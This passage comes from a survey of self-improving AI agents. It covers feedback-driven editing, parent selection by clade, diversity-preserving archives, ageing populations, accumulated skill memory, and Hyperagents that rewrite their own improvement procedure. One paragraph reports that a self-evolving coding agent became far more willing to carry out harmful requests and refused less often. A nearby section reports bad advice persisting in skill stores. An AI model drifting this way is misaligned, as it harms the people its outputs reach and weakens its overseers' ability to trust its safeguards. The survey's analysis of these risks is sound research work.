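Experiments outside the Darwin Gödel Machine give mixed evidence on how much the content of feedback matters. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, had a model revise its prompt after comparing its answers with an answer key. When they replaced the key with deliberately wrong answers, final accuracy did not drop significantly on any of three question sets. They attribute this to the revisions mostly adding general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to finish. Removing the key altogether did lower accuracy on one set of logic puzzles.

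In *Evo-Harness* (2026), detailed error messages raised an agent's score on one reasoning benchmark to 34.0%, while a bare pass or fail signal gave 29.9%, hardly better than no evolution. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of coding tasks, the agent scored about 67% with either kind of feedback. Failures seem to be more informative than successes. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026), 16.5% of revisions based on feedback that included failures set a new best score, compared with 9.1% of those based on successes alone.

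He also ran controlled experiments with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as both agent and editor. The agent followed a short set of written instructions to answer 180 reasoning questions. The editor then revised the instructions after seeing one failed question, the agent's response and the correct answer. In some trials the original instructions were sound, and in others He had added errors, such as a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten.

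| | Sound instructions | Instructions with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the edit | 79.4% | 53.3% |
| Chance of repairing the target | 52% | 61% |
| Chance of repairing another failure | 27% | 24% |
| Failures repaired per edit | about 10 of 37 | about 21 of 84 |
| Correct answers broken per edit | about 44 of 143 | about 11 of 96 |
| Average change in score | −19.0 points | +5.4 points |

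The edits to both the flawed and the sound instructions were clearly aimed, but only the flawed instructions got better. Most revisions of the sound instructions rewrote everything and dropped a line that limited the length of the reasoning and set the answer format. More than half of the broken answers were in the wrong format, had no answer line or ran out of space. Marking more leniently and letting cut-off answers continue recovered about half of the loss.

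The editor sometimes misdiagnosed an error even when it saw the correct answer. One planted rule required the model to write counts as words, so it answered "five" where the answer key had "5". In half of these cases, the editor concluded that the model had failed to follow the rule. None of the 12 revisions removed the rule's effect, and two worded the rule more firmly.

A second study kept the answer format fixed, so edits could no longer damage it, and measured scores on held-out questions. It also varied the feedback for the same target. With Qwen3-4B, showing the target's own failure raised the chance of repairing it by 20 points over showing another failure of the same category (95% interval 8.5 to 31.8). With Phi-4-mini, a model of similar size, the increase was 7 points and not statistically significant.

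These repairs raised held-out scores mainly when many failures shared one cause that the editor could change. With Qwen3-4B, edits to instructions containing the rounding rule raised scores by an average of 2.2 to 4.4 points, while edits to sound instructions lowered them by up to 1 point. Eight rounds of editing and selection gained 13 to 15 points by removing the rounding rule, and almost nothing when the instructions had no such rule.

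Limiting an agent's edits to the right section could matter more than showing it the right failure. In an experiment by He, Qwen3-4B repaired 65% of the held-out errors caused by the rounding rule when it was shown a failure from an unrelated category but could change only the arithmetic section. It repaired 8% when it got the same feedback but could rewrite everything.

In the last part of the study, an agent wrote short programs to query a shop's database, using helper functions that the editor could change. Some helpers contained planted bugs, such as reading only the first page of a customer's orders. Here, a similar failure worked as well as the target itself because both came from the same bug. Even without planted bugs, the agent made systematic mistakes, such as comparing dollars with cents, and edits confined to the right part of the code raised its held-out score by 9.8 points.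 He, however, chose that part using knowledge of the fault that an editor would not normally have.

Some evidence suggests that this applies to larger agents too. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), one of the most common failures of coding agents is stopping too early, and blocking exits before the agent has checked its work consistently gives one of the largest gains. The first change in the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench lineage, which checks for an empty patch before finishing, is of this type. However, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes edits that mostly record fixes for particular past failures. These edits save time on tasks the agent could already solve, but rarely turn a failure into a success.

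He's studies do not isolate the effect of a shared cause, because the flawed agents also started with lower scores. An agent with a low score has more failures to repair and fewer correct answers to lose. As an agent improves, an edit of the same quality becomes more likely to lower its score.

### Learning from more than one attempt

A single failed attempt may not contain enough information to locate its cause. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, therefore let the editor compare attempts. Their system makes three kinds of edit:

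- It can work from one failed attempt, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.
- It can give the editor two of the agent's attempts at different tasks, preferably both failures, and ask for a general fix to the pattern behind them.
- It can give the editor attempts at the same task by agents from two lineages. If one succeeded, the editor looks for what that agent did differently and adapts it to the code of the agent that failed.

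The archive already holds these attempts, so the comparisons need no extra test runs. The outer loop also picks tasks that some agent has failed before more often, which makes it more likely that several agents have attempted the same task.

Comparing outcomes resembles a process of elimination. Suppose a task requires five parts of an agent to work. If the agent fails, any of the five could be at fault. If it then fails a second task that uses only two of those parts, and both failures have the same cause, the fault must be in one of the two. Another agent's success can rule out parts in a similar way. Liu and colleagues prove that comparison raises the chance of a correct repair under assumptions like these, but two real failures may have different causes. In their simulations, they choose the size of the advantage, and when it is zero the system does no better than its predecessor.

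The experiments compare the system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine of Wang, Piękos and colleagues, which bases each edit on a single failure. Both used the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and were limited to 200 task evaluations and 24 edits. The agents tested on the last two benchmarks had evolved on Polyglot.

| Benchmark (subset) | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
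| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The best Polyglot agent scored 93.3% on the full benchmark, and 96.9% with the stronger model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The results on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual are better evidence that the changes were generally useful, because neither benchmark was used in the evolution.

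The contribution of each kind of comparison is less certain. The Polyglot score was 79.7% without comparisons between tasks and 74.6% without comparisons between lineages. The second score is below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9%, even though that system makes neither kind of comparison, which suggests that chance can move a run by several points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost kept them from running many repeats. The 15-point lead on Polyglot looks too large to be luck, but the 5-point lead on SWE-bench Verified amounts to only three tasks. The scores also don't show whether the edits were better at repairing the failures that prompted them or just better overall.

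### Predicting what an edit will do

Edits break almost as many tasks as they repair, so it would be useful to predict which tasks they will break. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 list the tasks that each of its edits would fix and those it might break. The predicted fixes came true 33.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for random guesses, and the predicted breakages came true 11.8% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guesses.

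The model's advantage over random guessing in predicting fixes is probably smaller than it looks, because the random guesses seem to cover all 89 tasks, including the roughly 70% that the agent already solved at the start. Random guesses among only the tasks it failed might be right about a fifth of the time. The model was also poor at predicting breakages, which made progress uneven from one round to the next.

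One remedy is to train the editor on the results of its edits. In *Harness-R1* (2026), a fairly small model learned from rerunning the agents it had edited. Its edited agents scored 53.6%, compared with 48.8% for agents edited by a much larger model without this training. The larger models wrote plausible edits but got no feedback on whether they worked.

In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) add a step that forecasts an edit's effect before the edited agent is tested. Their system builds on HyperAgents, which succeeded the Darwin Gödel Machine and lets the part that writes edits also change itself. After this editor drafts an edit, a separate program uses a language model to predict the result on each task. If the predicted score, corrected for past bias, is below the parent's score, the editor receives the forecast and can revise the edit once. The system then tests the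 child regardless of the final forecast. Every five generations, the system also proposes a new version of the forecasting program based on past errors, and adopts it only if it predicts the next five results better than the current version.

The starting agent solved 16.3% of 166 held-out Polyglot tasks. The median gain over five runs was 13.3 points with forecasts and 5.4 points for plain HyperAgents. Both methods had 40 generations, but forecasting and revising use extra computation. Averaged over those generations, the best score so far was 46% higher with forecasts. When the models processed equal amounts of text, the advantage shrank to 11%. Revising every edit with a forecast worked better than revising every edit without one, so the forecasts contributed something beyond a second look at the draft.

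The forecasts also improved with experience. Xie and colleagues compared each proposed revision of the forecasting program with the current version on later edits, and the revision had the smaller error in 19 of 28 cases. A program that had learned from paper reviewing and robotics tasks also helped with grading mathematics. The final agents were 4 points more accurate on held-out tasks with this program than with a new one.

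In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) use a much simpler predictor to choose among edits instead of revising them. They first test 96 edits, then fit a linear formula that predicts an edit's score from its parent's score and eight numbers summarising the text of the code change. At each later step, the system drafts eight edits and tests only the one with the highest predicted score.

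The predictions correlated only weakly with the measured results, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34, but choosing the edit with the best prediction out of eight can still help. If the quality of edits is normally distributed and the correlation is 0.25, the chosen edit should be about a third of a standard deviation better than average. At the first step, all eight edits had the same parent, so only the code change could distinguish them. The children chosen at that step scored 1.7 to 3.0 points higher on held-out tasks than children chosen without looking at the change.

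The predictor-based method finished with the highest average in all four combinations of two models and two benchmarks, but it beat the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents by only 0.1 to 2.7 points. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, the lead was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.9 to 4.7). Both methods had the same number of test runs. The predictor-based method used at least two thirds of its runs on the 96 initial edits, which left enough to test 24 further edits, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method could test 144 or more.

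## Which agents breed and how long they stay in the population

If a typical edit breaks almost as much as it repairs, progress depends heavily on which agents the outer loop copies. The loop selects the next parent and also determines how long each agent remains eligible to be selected. In a process with no set end, how long agents remain eligible matters more as the run continues.

### Choosing parents by score or by descendants

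The simplest rule always copies the agent with the best score. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead picks parents at random, with better odds for agents that have high scores and few working children. Both rules use an agent's score as a guide to how well its descendants will do.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between each agent's score and the best score among its descendants once a run had finished. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it was 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent, another system that favours high scorers. On Polyglot, the figures were 0.36 and 0.27. Measurement noise probably lowers these correlations somewhat, since a score from a few dozen tasks is only a rough measure of an agent's own ability. Still, with correlations this low, an agent with a middling score will quite often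 have better descendants than the top scorer.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its clade, which means the agent together with all its descendants. The name comes from the biologist Julian Huxley. The system's estimate of an agent's promise is

tests passed in the clade / tests taken in the clade.

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests, and its two children pass 4 and 5 of 20. A's clade has passed 21 of 60 tests, or 35%. Agent B passes 9 of 20, but its children pass 12 and 13, so its clade has passed 34 of 60, or 57%. Ranking the agents by their own scores puts A first, but ranking them by clade pass rate puts B first.

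The system leaves some room for chance. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures)),

counting passes and failures over the whole clade, and the agent with the highest number becomes the parent. Statisticians call this Thompson sampling. After only a few tests the draws vary widely, so a little-tested agent sometimes wins. After many tests they cluster near the pass rate. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so the choice becomes less random towards the end of a run.

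As Darzi and colleagues point out, the rule has no information about an agent without tests or descendants, so it gives that agent a uniformly random draw between 0 and 1, whatever its edit changed. On a benchmark where most agents pass 20% of the tasks, that draw will exceed 0.2 four times out of five. The rule therefore favors new agents early on, regardless of their quality.

Wang and colleagues also separated testing from breeding in the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new agent a whole batch of tests, even if it fails the early ones. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one test at a time, mostly to agents that have done well, and creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. Under this rule, a budget of 800 tests allows about 55 agents, with an average of 15 tests each. At 60 tests per agent,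 the same budget would cover 13 agents.

| | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified is only two tasks. The time saving is much larger, but some of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel rather than from choosing better parents. A longer run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks, gives better evidence that the agents improved. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, and from 34.8% to 40.1% on tasks from a related benchmark that the run had not used.

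The clade estimate's correlation with the score of an agent's best descendant was 0.51 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.87 on Polyglot. To avoid circular reasoning, Wang and colleagues left out the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant. The clade estimate still may not be a better guide than the agent's own score, because they measured each rule on its own system's family tree. The estimate also improves as descendants take their tests, while a score is available before an agent has any descendants.

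Darzi and colleagues compared clade-based selection with selection by the parent's score alone, using two models and two benchmarks. Clade-based selection scored higher in all four comparisons, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. This lead may come from testing many more children during the search, because the score-only method had already used most of its budget on preliminary edits.

Clades also have theoretical support. Wang and colleagues prove that a system could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine if it knew the expected score of the best agent that each clade would eventually contain. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The real system has only an average of past results, so a clade with one excellent agent and many poor ones can look mediocre. Giving the good agents more tests reduces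 this problem.

### Keeping different kinds of agent

A population selected only by score tends to fill up with close relatives of its top scorer. Quality-diversity methods instead keep the best agent or program of each kind. The best-known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evolve programs for tasks such as packing items into bins. The evaluator measures features of each program, such as its complexity, and divides the range of each feature into ten intervals, which together form a grid. A new program takes the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring program.

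A long program that scores 0.6 therefore can't replace a short one that scores 0.4, because they belong in different cells. The short program stays available as a parent and may contain an idea that the long one lacks. This protection depends on the designer's choice of features. A grid based on program length won't preserve two different strategies if the programs have the same length.

Dividing the population into islands protects variety. Peng and colleagues run three islands in a ring, each with its own grid and a language model agent that writes the programs. From time to time, each agent receives a list of the best programs on the neighbouring islands and decides whether to use them. The separation gives each island time to develop its own approach before competing with the others.

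The agents read about a quarter of the programs that migration offered them. They submitted 215 programs after reading one from another island. Of these, 169 improved their island's best score, but only 29 improved the best score of the whole run, so much of the benefit may have come from islands catching up with one another. Peng and colleagues did not run a version without migration, so the effect of migration is unknown.

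### Sharing experience between lineages

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a branch can get a useful tool that appeared in another branch only by inventing it again. Programs can also inherit across branches, since any agent can read another's files. Liu and colleagues used this ability in the Mendel Gödel Machine, where an editor can compare attempts by agents from two lineages. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) went further and made a group of agents the unit that reproduces.

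Their system picks two parents at a time. It records which tasks each agent has solved and calculates the distance between two agents as

1 − (tasks both solved) / √(tasks the first solved × tasks the second solved).

If two agents each solved 25 tasks and 20 of them were the same, the distance is 1 − 20/25, or 0.2. An agent's novelty is its average distance from the four agents most similar to it. The parents are the two agents with the highest values of

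score × √novelty.

An agent with a score of 0.60 and a novelty of 0.04 gets 0.12, so it ranks below one with a score of 0.45 and a novelty of 0.16, which gets 0.18. Quadrupling an agent's novelty has the same effect as doubling its score, although Weng and colleagues describe novelty as a mild bias. An agent that solves exactly the same tasks as four others gets zero, whatever its score. This stops near-copies from taking over, but it could also block the best agent if several edited versions of it solved the same tasks.

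Both parents then receive the same pool of experience, which contains the code changes that produced each parent and each parent's attempt at a task it had failed, with the log and the result. The parents each use this pool to edit their own code, producing two children.

The best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. The higher-scoring agent had eight of the nine tools that Weng and colleagues identified as most important, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had five. The other four had appeared in other branches, but that agent never acquired them.

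These differences are large, but the two systems differ in their rule for choosing parents as well as in sharing, so the comparison does not show how much sharing contributed. Both systems also switched to a stronger model partway through, which probably explains part of the rise from a starting score of 20.0%. Weng and colleagues emphasise that the winner drew on 17 ancestors, compared with 9 for its rival, which is roughly what one would expect when two agents contribute to each child instead of one.

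In a separate experiment, Weng and colleagues tested sharing more directly by planting a bug in an agent's code and counting the rounds of evolution needed to repair it. Agents working alone took five rounds on average over five trials, while those paired with a healthy agent from the same group took 1.4. A working example of nearly the same code makes a bug easier to find, and agents in a system without sharing don't have that help.

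### Removing agents by age

The Darwin Gödel Machine never removes agents from its archive. Storing a few text files takes almost no space, but every agent can still be chosen to breed based on a score that may be months old and that nobody has rechecked.

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, gave every member of the population a limited life. They were evolving the designs of neural networks that classify images, and each design had to go through training before they could measure its accuracy. Their algorithm keeps a population of 100 designs and repeats four steps:

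1. Draw 25 designs at random, with repeats allowed.
2. Copy the most accurate of them and make a small random change to the copy.
3. Train and test the copy, then add it to the population.
4. Remove the oldest design, whatever its accuracy.

The usual method, called tournament selection, has the same first three steps but then removes the worst of the 25, so a good design can stay for the whole experiment. With ageing, every design leaves after 100 cycles, which is half a percent of a run that evaluates 20,000 designs. The algorithm still records every design, including those that can no longer breed, and returns the most accurate one at the end.

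Under this rule, a design can last only by passing from parent to child. Every child is trained and tested again, so a design that did well by luck is unlikely to keep doing well.

Real and colleagues report that limited lifetimes can give better results than ordinary tournament selection. Their main experiments compared this method, called ageing evolution, with reinforcement learning and random search, running each five times. Evolution found accurate designs sooner than reinforcement learning, and its final networks were about as accurate but needed less computation. An enlarged version of one evolved network set a record of 83.9% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. These results show that a method with ageing can work very well, but they don't show how much of its success comes from ageing, because the main experiments didn't compare it with ordinary tournament selection.

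Gregory Hornby (2006) used age differently in *ALPS* (age-layered population structure). Age belongs to the inherited material, so a child of an old lineage starts out old. The population is split into layers by age, and individuals compete only within their layer. Lineages move up as they get older. Hornby regularly refilled the bottom layer with random newcomers, which had time to improve before competing with established lineages. He reported that ALPS produced better designs than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm or one that repeatedly restarted, and did so more reliably. Real and colleagues note that ALPS needs two extra settings, the number of layers and the age gap between them, while their method only requires tracking which individual is oldest.

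Hornby's rule protects newcomers from old lineages, whereas ageing evolution removes individuals and lets their lineages continue. Hornby's rule may be harder to apply to self-rewriting agents, because a random program will almost never be a working coding agent, while a random neural network can be a reasonable start. The bottom layer would need fresh copies of the ancestor or agents that a language model wrote from scratch.

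Removal can also depend on how well a program is doing now. In *Continuous On-line Evolution of Agent Behaviours with Cartesian Genetic Programming* (Nunes and Antunes, 2014), each of 100 simulated agents had five small programs for steering through a landscape. When the agents tested and replaced these programs continuously, genetic diversity collapsed. In another version, an agent kept its current program while that program earned enough energy, and switched when the energy ran low. In an easy landscape, agents using this rule earned about as much energy without evolution as with it, probably because they already had a program good enough to keep.

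Most experiments with self-rewriting agents are too short for ageing to matter. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run had 80 iterations, and only about half of the children worked, so a population with room for 100 agents would never have had to remove one.

### The lucky immortal

Suppose 100 agents each have a true success rate of 0.5, and each takes one test of 60 tasks. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 0.065. The best of the 100 scores will be about 0.66 on average, so the top agent solves around 40 tasks instead of 30, even though it is no better than the others. If edits make no difference, every child will also have a true success rate of 0.5.

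If the best scorer always breeds and never takes another test, it remains the parent until a luckier child solves at least 41 tasks. Each child has a 0.31% chance of doing so, so the wait averages about 320 children, four times the length of the Darwin Gödel Machine's run.

A lucky score does less damage when parents are chosen by a weighted draw. The lucky agent, with 40 tasks solved, has a sigmoid value of 0.84 in the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, compared with 0.50 for an average agent. Without the formula's penalty for having children, this agent would breed 1.7 times as often as an average one for as long as the process ran.

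With the penalty, the lucky agent's weight falls to 0.42 after one child, below that of an average agent with no children. But the lucky agent keeps some advantage, because the other agents' weights also fall as they breed. An agent with sigmoid value a and c children has new children at a rate proportional to a/(1 + c), so over a long run 1 + c grows in proportion to √a. This gives the lucky agent a permanent advantage of about 30% more children than an average agent, compared with about 70% more without the penalty.

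Removing the oldest agent ends the lucky agent's advantage completely, but not immediately. With Real and colleagues' settings, the lucky agent appears in the sample of 25 in 22% of cycles (1 − 0.99²⁵) and wins each time unless another agent has matched its score. It could therefore have about 22 children in its 100 cycles, while the average agent has one. The algorithm then removes it, and its children have only their own scores, which average 0.5. If the algorithm instead removed the worst agent in each sample, it would almost never remove the lucky one.

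Retesting directly corrects a score inflated by luck. After 60 new tasks, the lucky agent would have passed about 70 of 120 in total, or 0.58. The clade estimate makes a similar correction without retesting the agent. If four children each attempted 60 tasks, the agent and its children together would have passed about 160 of 300, or 0.53.

In practice, agents differ in ability, so the leader is usually better than average as well as lucky, and removing it can lose a good design. Real and colleagues' algorithm limits this loss by sometimes adding an exact copy of the parent, which is trained and tested like any other child. An agent system could do the same to keep good designs in the population without carrying over lucky scores.

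An agent's score can go out of date even if it was accurate when given. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (Yu and Yang, 2026) describes agents that are sets of written guidance and skills for a standard coding agent, which work on improving a piece of scientific software. In each round, two agents start from the same material, and the one with the better result gains rating while the other loses it, as in chess. Yu and Yang then took the best-rated agent from a finished run and used it, unchanged, to run the whole search again from the start. Of the two repeat runs, one finished behind both runs that had used the original, unevolved agent, and the other finished between them. Yu and Yang suggest that the agent had become suited to refining good software and was worse at the early stages. With two runs per condition, the evidence is only suggestive, but it is a reason to be careful with an old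 agent's high rating.

### One long-running agent or many fresh starts

An agent can also run indefinitely and keep everything it has tried in its conversation history. The alternative is to stop it regularly and pass selected files to a new agent.

In Peng and colleagues' system, each island has one persistent agent that edits programs, submits them for scoring, and can run its own experiments between submissions. They compared the system with OpenEvolve, which makes a separate request to the language model for every new program, and with a version of their own system in which the agents persisted but could not run experiments. They used two tasks and three language models, and ran each combination five times.

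The full system produced the best programs on average in every case. On bin packing with one model, its solutions used 3.4% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.5% for the persistent agent without experiments and 5.7% for OpenEvolve. The persistent agent without experiments did not differ significantly from OpenEvolve in any of six comparisons. The better programs therefore seem to come from the experiments rather than from persistence, although five runs could easily miss a small effect of persistence. Persistence did save money, as the agent without experiments cost less than OpenEvolve in every comparison. It also needed half as many program evaluations.

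Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026), in *AgentGA*, tested a system that keeps three solutions and starts new agents with empty conversations in each round. Most of the new agents get a copy of a parent's workspace, including its code, notes and earlier attempts. A child replaces the solution in its slot only if it scores better. The copy leaves out whatever the parent had inherited, so old material reaches later generations only if each agent carries it forward. The tests used 16 past Kaggle competitions, in which entrants build models to make predictions from tables of data.

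| Arrangement | Average share of human teams beaten |
|---|---|
| One agent in one long conversation | 61.2% |
| Fresh agents that inherit nothing, stopped when progress stalls | 65.8% |
| Fresh agents that inherit nothing, full 20 rounds | 67.3% |
| Fresh agents that inherit a workspace | 71.1% |

The single agent was allowed 180 attempts, nominally the same as a full run of the system with fresh agents. In 14 of the 16 competitions, it stopped before using 90% of them. It made a median of 22.5 attempts before declaring itself finished, often explaining that further work would only chase noise. In 11 of those 14 competitions, the system with fresh agents went on to find a solution that scored better in its own tests.

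Tan and colleagues' comparison is better evidence about stopping than about the merits of a long memory. The system with inheritance ran 4.7 times as many experiments as the single agents and cost 20.7 times as much in model fees. The value of inheritance is also uncertain, since it added 5.4 points over fresh agents under the same stopping rule, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 12.3.

In practice, both approaches carry part of the past forward and drop the rest. In half of Peng and colleagues' 30 main runs, at least one agent's conversation grew so long that the system had the agent summarise it and continue from the summary. Tan and colleagues' fresh agents spent about a seventh of their tool calls on inherited files. The quality of what a system carries forward may therefore matter more than whether the same agent continues.

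### What builds up in memory

Many agents store skills, which are short written instructions based on earlier work. The agent reads them before each new task, so a skill can influence its behaviour long after the skill's source is gone from the agent's memory.

In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) let an agent collect skills over five rounds of 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of difficult command-line work. With three handwritten skills, the agent solved 46%. One version then added every skill it wrote, while the other tested each skill before using it.

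| Round | Skills, all accepted | Tasks solved | Skills, tested first | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

The tests have two stages. A skill must first be in the right format, must not lower the score on 14 separate tasks, and must pass a language model's check for false or contradictory advice. The system then adds skills to a set one at a time, keeping each only if it improves the set's overall performance. Without this second stage, the agent ended with 58 skills and solved 64%, which suggests that skills that are harmless separately can conflict.

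Shang and colleagues identified eight harmful skills in the final store, but deleting them recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost since round 3. Deleting every skill written under their influence as well recovered 6.7 points. The agent sees its old skills when it writes new ones, so bad advice can remain in later skills after the original is deleted, and errors may compound over the rounds.

Restoring a saved copy of the store from round 3 would bring back the earlier advice, so Shang and colleagues overstate the damage when they call it irreversible. But it would be hard to remove the bad advice while keeping everything useful that came later.

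The size of the effect is also uncertain. The scores come from the same 50 tasks that produced the skills, and each has a margin of error of about 15 points. A fall of 12 points is only six tasks, though Shang and colleagues argue that the opposite trends could not arise by chance. On 25 held-out tasks, the tested skills raised the score from 32% to 44%, a gain of three tasks. Even the full store of 179 skills helped on a different benchmark of single commands, where the score was 65.5%, compared with 57.5% for the handwritten skills and 69.0% for the tested ones. The harm may be limited to longer tasks, where one bad instruction can affect many later steps.

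A strict limit on memory can make agents lose earlier abilities. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) examines agents with room for 30 skills. As the agents moved from one type of task to another, new skills overwrote old ones and they became worse at the earlier work. Consolidating skills with a method designed to preserve existing abilities reduced the loss.

A coding score would miss some kinds of harm. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent collected strategies from three rounds of ordinary SWE-bench tasks. With these strategies in its memory, the share of harmful coding requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and the agent's refusal rate fell by 45%. A gate that tested each strategy only on coding tasks could have accepted all of them.

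### When selection favours death

In all of these systems, the designer decides whether agents die. Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2015) argued in *Programed Death is Favored by Natural Selection in Spatial Systems* that evolution can favor a limited lifespan for its own sake. Biologists usually hold that it cannot, because an individual that dies on schedule gives up offspring it could have had.

In some models of evolution, organisms live on a grid and reproduce only into neighbouring places. They depend on a resource that they can exhaust locally and that takes time to recover. An organism that lives indefinitely may have more offspring at first, but its descendants live nearby and inherit a depleted neighbourhood. A lineage whose members die earlier leaves more of the resource for later generations. Over many generations, this benefit can outweigh the disadvantage to each individual, and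 selection then favours the shorter lifespan.

The result depends on local reproduction. In a well-mixed population, the resource that one death saves is available to all organisms, including rivals that live longer, so dying early brings the lineage no special benefit. The resource must also be exhaustible, and its depletion must last long enough to affect an organism's descendants.

An ordinary archive of agents does not meet these conditions, because the outer loop can choose a parent from anywhere in it and an old agent stored there uses almost no resources. Islands would come closer to meeting them if each had its own limited budget for tests, because an old agent that kept breeding would use up tests that its descendants needed. Lifespan would also have to be heritable. In Real and colleagues' algorithm, every design has the same lifespan, so selection cannot act on it.

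## Letting a system change its own method of improvement

Most of the systems described so far can rewrite an agent, but not the procedure that decides what to rewrite. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, o1 always proposes the changes. If o1 consistently misses a kind of weakness, the agents are unlikely to overcome it, however good they become at editing code. A second program could improve the proposal step, but then nothing would improve the second program. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this an infinite regress, since each new level moves the limit without removing it. They instead make the improver part of the code it improves, an idea with a long history in evolutionary computing.

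### Mutation rates that evolve with the individual

In the 1960s and 1970s, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies, which improve lists of numbers such as the dimensions of a machine part. Each mutation adds a random amount to the numbers, and somebody has to choose the typical size of that amount. Suppose the best value is 0 and a candidate is at 50. Mutations with a standard deviation of 10 or 0.1 both move it closer about half the time, but the larger ones move it a hundred times as far on average. If the candidate is at 0.5, the larger mutations move it closer only 4% of the time, while the smaller ones still do so about half the time.

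Schwefel let each candidate carry its own step size, σ, and pass it on. Reproduction first changes the step size and then uses the new one to change the candidate's value, x:

σ′ = σ · e^(τz₁)

x′ = x + σ′z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and τ is a constant. Selection depends only on the new value x′, but a child with a good x′ also carries the step size that produced it, so useful step sizes spread along with good candidates.

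This doesn't end the regress, because a person still chooses τ. But a poor choice of τ usually does less harm than a poor choice of σ, so moving the human choice up a level is still worthwhile. The method also favours short-term results. Small steps rarely make a child much worse, so the step size can shrink too early and leave the population stuck far from the best solution.

A similar idea works with language models. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) describes Promptbreeder, a system that evolves task prompts together with the prompts that tell a model how to mutate them.

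### Programs that write their own offspring

Evolving a step size changes only one number in a rule that a person wrote. In 2001, Lee Spector proposed letting the whole rule evolve. In his autoconstructive evolution, every program contains the code that produces its children. The programs are in Push, a language in which a program can take apart and assemble code as easily as it handles numbers.

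In Spector's first system, Pushpop, the outer loop still scores programs on a problem and favours the better ones, but each program's own code builds its children. A child inherits this reproductive code, possibly altered, so methods of making children evolve along with methods of solving the problem.

A program that copies itself exactly passes on its good score every time, but its lineage never improves. Spector therefore barred exact copies, and later versions had stricter tests of whether a program could keep producing varied offspring.

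Autoconstruction also makes the search harder, because a program has to both solve the problem and produce good children, and a random program rarely does either well. The early systems solved only fairly simple problems. An agent built on a language model starts out much better, because the model can write sensible edits from the first generation.

### How Hyperagents work

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent that does coding tasks and also edits its own code, in the hope that getting better at coding will improve its edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the same link between coding and self-editing, but other skills may not have this link. For example, an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't necessarily get better at changing its own code.

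Hyperagents, first released in March 2026 and revised in November, extends the Darwin Gödel Machine to other kinds of work. A hyperagent is a single Python program with two parts. The task agent does the assigned work, and the meta agent can modify both the task agent and itself.

Both parts start out simple. The task agent sends the task to a language model and returns the answer. The meta agent has a shell and a file editor. It receives the location of the code and of earlier test results, the number of iterations left, and an instruction to modify any part of the code. Iterations run much as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that the parent's meta agent decides what to change and edits a copy of the whole program. The evaluator tests only the copy's task agent. If the copy later becomes a parent, its own meta agent, with any changes it inherited, makes the next edit.

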